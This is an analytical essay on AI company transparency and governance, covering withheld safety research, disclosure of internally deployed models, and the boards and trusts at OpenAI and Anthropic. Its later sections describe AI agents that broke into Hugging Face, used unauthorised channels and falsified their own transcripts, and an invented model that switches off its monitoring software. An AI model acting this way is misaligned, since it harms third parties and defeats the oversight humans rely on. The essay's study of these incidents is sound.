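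The essay expresses confidence that companies keep some safety research private, but much less confidence about why, and says that the innocent explanations "may well suffice". That is a sensible reading of the evidence overall, though it fits some cases better than others. Lack of time explains why researchers never write a paper, but not why a manager would block a finished one, as DeepMind's scientists described.

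Another commenter doubted that companies have a commercial motive to research the largest risks. Customers care whether a model works reliably, but they have little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, because human extinction would affect everyone, whichever company they had bought from. Customers who did care would want the company to share its methods, since that would reduce the danger further. The writer replied that reliability and safety from catastrophe overlap. A model that secretly used a company's computers for its own tasks would be expensive and might also be a sign of catastrophic risk.

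The commenter agreed about that example, but the objection narrows the argument a good deal. Companies have more reason to hoard work that also improves their products than research that matters only for preventing a catastrophe. Fear of embarrassment is the more plausible motive for hoarding the second kind.

The essay also drew a parallel with self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". This shows that companies can hoard safety knowledge even when customers and regulators demand safety before a product goes on the road. AI companies face less of that pressure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

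If companies hoarded safety research, other companies might release models that they could have made safer, and outside researchers would waste time repeating work or avoid a subject because they assumed that the companies were already studying it. Companies could prevent some of the first harm by sharing methods privately, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists. In March 2025 the forum announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, but the public description does not mention sharing remedies. When a commenter asked about the forum's staff, budget and independence, the essay's writer conceded that it had been a mistake to recommend supporting the forum without checking how well it worked.

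### What a count of published papers shows

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined what companies do publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They removed about half with a keyword search, then used an AI model to identify 1,178 of the rest as safety and reliability research, based on titles and abstracts, and to sort those into eight subjects. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors at each.

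The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The researchers searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. On behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, they counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers. They found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

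This gap is worrying because the companies hold records of how people use their products that outside researchers mostly can't see. But safety made up about 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies publish unusually little on safety relative to their other research.

The count also found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention the *Financial Times* report as a possible explanation, but they also point out that DeepMind had taken on responsibility for Gemini and was no longer purely a research laboratory. Publications also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no product like Gemini to protect, so something other than corporate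 secrecy probably explains part of the decline.

Some of the study's figures are rough. A paper on how chatbots change people's minds would not count as persuasion research if its title and abstract used a different word. The data also seem to lack an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, while the study counts fewer than 18,000 for OpenAI in total. More importantly, a count of published papers does not show how many went unpublished. If OpenAI published ten safety papers in a year, it might have finished eleven or a hundred. Finding out would require the company's internal list of completed projects.

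### Late system cards and internal models

People can at least try a released model for themselves, even when its developer has not explained how the model was tested. In the spring of 2025, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks before Google published any safety results. Fortune covered complaints that the eventual report was thin and worrying.

Google's promise to the White House set no deadline, so outsiders had no date to hold it to. But people need a system card most when a model comes out, because that is when they decide whether to rely on it. If Google had finished its tests before the release, it could have published at least a summary the same day. Otherwise, it released a model before it had finished testing it, which is much more serious than publishing a system card late.

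When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have neither a system card nor a model to try. Companies increasingly use their best models to write training code, produce training data and test other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such a model, if it had goals of its own, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The public could then be at risk without knowing that the model exists.

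Anthropic's Mythos Preview mattered before its release because staff used it widely during the later stages of its development. By the company's own figures, they became about four times as productive on average. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before allowing this wide use. Some readers will think a day is far too short, a criticism they can make only because Anthropic disclosed the figure.

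Charnock and colleagues include publicly available models in their proposal if a company also uses them for important internal work, because the danger comes from what the model can reach inside the company. They suggest four kinds of disclosure.

| Subject | What the company would disclose | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of the company's computing | Rivals could learn its plans and speed up in response |
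| Use | What the models work on, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work people review | It could reveal valuable methods or attract criticism |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, and how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what it does after an incident | It could expose weak internal rules |

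Their answer to most of the objections is to publish a summary and give the details to regulators or to an evaluator such as METR. They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. California, New York and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use, but the laws leave open much of what the reports should contain. For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

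1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the system that trains its best models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most useful, because the answer includes a number. A company can describe its safeguards without committing to anything. But if it had to report, for example, that people reviewed a fifth of the changes, mostly by reading summaries written by another model, outsiders would learn a lot about how far it relied on AI to build AI.

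The main weakness of the proposal is that outsiders could not check the answers without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later use their written reports against them. This is too optimistic, because a company that never looked for a problem can truthfully report that it knows of none. Charnock and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that companies may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to publish what they find.

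Giving outsiders access works better. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 METR also assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, after the four companies let it examine their strongest ones. The companies agreed to this access, so the approach does not help with a company that refuses it.

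### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence has kept more of its work private than any other company discussed here. When Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched it in June 2024, they said that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product, and they planned to sell nothing before building it. They meant to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They said their business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure.

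Safe Superintelligence gave a different reason from MIRI's for working this way. MIRI kept its research private because it feared that other people would use it to build dangerous machines, while Safe Superintelligence mostly wanted to avoid the distraction of releasing products and competing for customers. That is a decent reason for not selling a chatbot, but it does not explain why the company has published almost none of its research, since a team can write papers without having any customers.

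Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had doubts from the start, and *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* includes some of them. One wanted Gross and Levy to explain whether they objected only to short-term commercial pressure and still expected to profit immensely from AGI. Another saw a disturbing pattern in which unhappy engineers leave an AI company to found a supposedly safer one, which becomes another competitor in the race. A third did not see why anyone should trust Sutskever after he helped legitimise Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. These comments are reactions to an announcement, not evidence of what the company has done, but the company has since released very little that could address them.

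By August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion and still had no product, which makes the question about profit more pressing. Its investors will eventually want a return, even if they are willing to wait longer than most.

Sutskever himself has become less sure about staying private until the end. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw an advantage in keeping out of the daily competition between AI companies. But he had come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI in use gradually, because it is hard to imagine without seeing it.

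Safe Superintelligence promised to keep safety ahead of capability, but it has published no measure of either, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise. The first of Charnock and colleagues' four questions is about which behaviours a company watches for and what it would do if it saw one. Safe Superintelligence could answer that without telling a competitor how to build anything.

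## Who can overrule the leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic

If a company keeps its safety work private, the public has to hope that somebody inside can see the evidence and overrule the people in charge. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic tried to arrange this. OpenAI put a charity in control of a business, and Anthropic gave an independent trust the right to choose most of its directors. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in November 2023 but had to take him back within days. Anthropic's trust has never publicly clashed with the company's leaders, so outsiders have to judge its strength mostly from documents.

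### OpenAI's board and the removal of Altman

From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of its for-profit arm. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to investors. Investors' returns were capped, at a hundred times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company.

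On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. The board said in a statement Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job. The statement gave no example and did not specify whether his lack of candour concerned safety.

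The directors had the legal right to do this, but they had not won the support they needed. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed it too. Staff had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if the company did. Many may also have sincerely believed that the board was wrecking OpenAI without good reason, because it hadn't explained its decision to them.

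Altman returned four days later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Stokel-Walker (2026) concludes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the bodies meant to oversee AI companies may be weaker than they look. That is fair, but the episode is unusual. It shows that a board can hardly dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining why, but not whether a board with a well-prepared public case would have won.

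Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, but her claims are specific and she made them under her own name. Bret Taylor, who had become chairman when Altman returned, replied that he was disappointed Toner was still revisiting the matter and pointed to the findings of an outside review.

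The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The firm found that they had moved too fast, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

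OpenAI never published the full report. Taylor and Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, oversaw the review, and both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. The findings may still be right, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. The finding about safety also offers limited reassurance, because a board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company's tests, and directors who cannot trust him cannot judge whether the products are safe.

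### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

OpenAI's old structure made it harder to raise money, and in December 2024 the company proposed a new one in which the nonprofit would have owned shares in the business without controlling it. Former employees, charities and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them at least not to oppose its plan.

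OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the OpenAI Foundation received a 26 per cent stake and kept control. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, most of the money will therefore go to shareholders, whereas the old arrangement would have sent much of it to the charity.

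The attorneys general obtained some useful conditions in return. A memorandum with California confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions require the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

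The committee can step in after management has decided on a release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The order matters because the committee has to stop something that management has already approved, probably with a launch date in view.

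Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Altman was one of them when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals would have. But she said it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when the same people serve on both boards. Two directors are partly protected from this temptation. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, may observe the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote.

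On paper, the committee is stronger than the 2023 board was in one respect, because it can delay a model without dismissing anyone. The old board's most obvious power was to dismiss the chief executive, which staff saw as an attack on the whole company. Aprill warned that outsiders can hardly tell how well a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. A yearly count of how often the committee asked for more tests or delayed a release would help them judge this without revealing technical secrets.

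### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders added a trust to an ordinary public benefit corporation. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, which pay no dividends and carry no vote on most shareholder business but let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of these directors would grow as the company reached milestones based on time and money raised.

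The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) used the company's certificate of incorporation and its announcements to work out who held each seat in October 2026. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats filled by common shareholders, and the investor Yasmin Razavi represented holders of preferred shares.

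The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left six directors, and the trust's three could only tie a vote if the other three opposed them. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had no actual majority for about five months. It could have restored one at any time by appointing somebody, and loops thought it should have done so sooner.

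The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, with its founders involved. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement a gamble on their character.

There should be five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four who were serving in October 2026:

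- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating

The fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Companies often hire people they know and respect, and nobody has produced evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Banning such jobs for two or three years would be an easy way to remove that reason.

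When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that the trustees own none of its shares and are independent of its managers and investors. It also describes them as experts in fields including AI safety, but none of the four made a career in AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's stock-market filing, writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees can ask experts for advice, but if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would find it hard to tell who was right.

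### What Anthropic has published about the trust

For three years the main complaint about Anthropic's trust was that outsiders could not read its rules. Anthropic had said from the start that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It described this as a failsafe for an experimental design, but did not say how large the majority had to be. In 2024 AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter clarified some of the voting thresholds but left most of AI Lab Watch's concerns unanswered.

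The complaint was still reasonable in October 2026. On 7 October, loops noted that the trust agreement was private, as was a "Voting Agreement" that might bind the trust to elect particular directors. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and said that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules that govern it.

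On 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. They include an investors' rights agreement and what Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, calls "the trust and founder agreements". Critics who still describe the trust agreement as unpublished are therefore out of date. Rijo's inventory includes a stockholders' agreement but no Voting Agreement. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the companies go public, so the old one may no longer matter, but it could have shaped the current board.

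Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, but the targets are redacted. US securities rules allow such redactions when the information is confidential and not material to investors. They still matter for safety, because outsiders cannot tell how much it would cost Anthropic to delay a product.

### The founders' votes after the listing

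Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of share. The table also draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total on general matters | Yes |
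| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

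Anthropic's seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, far less than their share of the votes. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders' ordinary shares also carry votes, so they control a little more than 50.1 per cent of the votes. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

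If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and the founders could give away almost all their wealth and keep control.

The founders can choose three directors, but their 50.1 per cent does not let them elect or remove the trust's four. The trust has no vote on general matters such as shareholder proposals. Each side can obstruct the other, and the design works only while both accept the result.

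The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over safety, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way.

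### An invented launch that the trust opposes

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. In late tests, Heron sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The testers want eight more weeks to find out why. The chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are good enough and that a rival will release something similar in April. The trustees hear about the disagreement and side with the testers.

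The trustees, who advise the company's leaders on major decisions, could start by asking the chief executive to wait, but he can ignore their advice. Before the listing, the certificate also required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops assumed that this was meant to let the trust act through its directors. An ordinary launch, in which customers use Heron on Anthropic's own systems, might not count as a transfer.

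The trustees would next turn to the four directors they had elected. A majority of the board can order a chief executive to wait, and can replace him if he refuses. But directors owe their duty to the company, not to whoever elected them. One of the four might honestly believe that releasing Heron was right, and losing that vote would leave the trust's side with three out of seven.

The trustees could then remove that director and elect another. This is their real power, and it is considerable, but they would have to find someone willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during a dispute. If the seat stayed empty, the board might split three to three. The chief executive would then win under the tie-break in the certificate that applied before the listing.

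If the trust got its majority, the founders could overrule it only by dissolving it, which would require all of them to agree and then win the shareholder vote. A listed company needs weeks to organise such a vote, so the testers might have had most of their eight weeks by the time it took place. The threat of dissolution would probably matter more than dissolution itself, because trustees who expected to lose might back down earlier.

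Public shareholders could do very little to stop or force the launch, but staff could do much more. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, an average of roughly $44 million each. They might back the testers, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. They might also revolt against a board that seemed to be damaging the company, as OpenAI's staff did when they had much less to lose.

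At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt the same launch directly, without persuading the commercial board or replacing anybody, and Altman could not lawfully overrule it. OpenAI therefore has the clearer way to stop a single model. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the business, because none of them sits on its board, but they have to work through other people. Frazier, discussing the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, could not recall any explicit rule that the board has the last word on releasing a dangerous model.

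### Is founder control good for safety?

Anthropic defends its structure as protection against investors who want quick profits. This argument is reasonable. Shareholders who could replace the board might do so the first time it delayed a valuable product, but under the present rules they can only complain or sell. The protection is meant to outlast the founders. Once the founders' special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

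Companies also often sell shares with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 per cent of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic differs mainly in giving a separate trust control of most of the board.

But this defence covers only pressure from outside shareholders. The founders have commercial reasons of their own, since each owns a stake worth more than $20 billion and they all need to keep their company ahead of its rivals. Their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth should weaken the personal motive but not remove it, because a higher share price would still leave them richer and give them more to donate. If the founders became careless, the same protection would also make it harder for investors to stop them.

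Anthropic also uses an exemption that weakens a more ordinary check, the independent nominating committee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need one. KSL reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust can still elect whomever it likes to the board seats it controls, but it is odd for a company to use a body meant to restrain its leaders as the legal basis for letting one of them help nominate directors. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee had only two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom has a background in AI research.

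Public benefit status lets directors put the public ahead of profit, which can be valuable, but it does less than its name suggests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other factors. But directors with this freedom can also decide that a quick release serves the public best. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society.

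Few people could challenge that decision in court. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue directors for failing to balance the interests properly, but gives the public no such right. Shareholders who sue usually want more profit. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage here because two attorneys general negotiated its conditions and can act if the company breaks them.

Anthropic has disclosed more since it decided to go public. Besides the exhibits, it has published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), and it plans to publish one every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report assesses Anthropic against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed itself, so the trustees' comments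 are the nearest thing in the report to an outside opinion. They would be most useful if the trustees wrote about decisions they had opposed.

The prospectus is useful because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic warned in it that its safeguards might prove inadequate and that people might get round them. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and how much it would sacrifice for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors may feel misled when the company first gives up a lot of revenue for safety. That would put a board that wants to delay a launch in a bad position.

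### How Anthropic has revised its safety framework

A board can stop a launch more easily if the launch would break a promise the company has already made. Anthropic made such promises in September 2023 in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy, but the trustees could not veto a change.

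The second version, in October 2024, made the policy more flexible. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between tests for dangerous capabilities from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had sometimes forced researchers to rush tests when they could have been improving them. It also dropped a promise to define the fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. But it added a way for staff to report violations and, a few months after the dispute over its severance agreements, ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns.

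A smaller change in May 2025 drew more suspicion because of its timing. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at the third level, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that the company had quietly weakened the requirement. Anthropic regarded the change as clarifying which threats the standard was meant to address. Insiders are very hard to defend against, so the narrower promise may have been the honest one, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume good faith when it changes a standard days before having to meet it.

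The third version, in February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, but this does not cover the case where it is level with them.

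Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had become more interested in competing over AI than in regulating it, and that no single company could achieve some of the highest levels of security. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but it was already clear in 2023 that there would be competitors, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

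In the new version, Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. These give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but a report can show that a model is dangerous without obliging anyone to act.

Amodei returned to the question in September 2026 with an essay on "pacing" the development of the most capable models. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry joined in. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to NPR. He attached no condition about competitors, although the written policy of February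 had one, so a director who wanted to delay a launch would have to decide whether to hold him to the promise or the policy.

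## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Directors who must decide whether a model is safe depend mostly on what the company's own staff tell them. An outside evaluator can give them and the public a second account, but only if the company grants it access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports the findings and describes in unusual detail the terms the two organisations worked under.

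### What OpenAI agreed to

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who joined them under contract. Cotra had once publicly doubted that AI companies would keep to their safety policies, and Greenblatt had accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard, so the investigators were not known for going easy on companies.

They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. It limited them to seven questions:

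1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

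The first six questions resemble those in METR's earlier proposal for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That was a fair request, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. But the seventh question directs attention to a flaw in somebody else's test, while the agreement left out questions about how OpenAI had trained the agents.

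METR had also proposed examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The outside investigation's scope excluded these questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

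OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI staff had already said at a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The end date suits a study of the attack on Hugging Face, because the last meaningful attack happened that day, but it is less suited to finding out why the agents behaved as they did or how much damage they could do.

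METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, since METR can't pay salaries with it. But the investigators could not have done the work without this access, and they also needed OpenAI's permission to use it quickly. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million by the third visit. It could have slowed the investigation drastically by leaving the limit unchanged.

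### Why the investigators went back twice

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with a partial copy of the messages agents had sent each other and about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

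OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. This time they tested the records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later traced six, then ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

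For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple search, which it explained to the investigators. The investigators repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the enlarged set. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

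The extra data changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, although all those they found looked like small tests. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would probably not have heard about this from METR.

OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the investigators had no right to them. On 3 August they had sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader records, adding that they were willing to publish without them as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first decided to go ahead without most of the extra records because collecting them would take a long time. It changed its mind after the second draft made clear how much might be missing. The right to describe the gaps was therefore useful,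 because a company that dislikes the description can hand over the missing data.

Shortly before it reached the agreement, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which is a useful standard for judging what METR got.

| What METR said investigators would need | What it got from OpenAI |
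|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the agreed period by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
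| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, with more work on drafts in between |

OpenAI said that it had locked the main model away after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from running the most informative experiment, which was to put the model in a similar situation and see what it did. METR had acknowledged in its proposal that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and this was plainly a narrower investigation.

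### How the redaction statement works

The investigators secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report before publication. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark for readers where OpenAI had removed something.

METR and OpenAI might not always agree on what to remove, so METR put a summary statement on the first page. Suppose the investigators had concluded that the agents cooperated because of a particular training method, and OpenAI wanted the description of the method taken out. The investigators could replace it with a note that OpenAI had removed a detail about training. If OpenAI refused to allow even the note, the investigators would have to say in the summary statement that something important was missing. Readers would then know to be careful with the conclusions, even without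 learning what had been removed.

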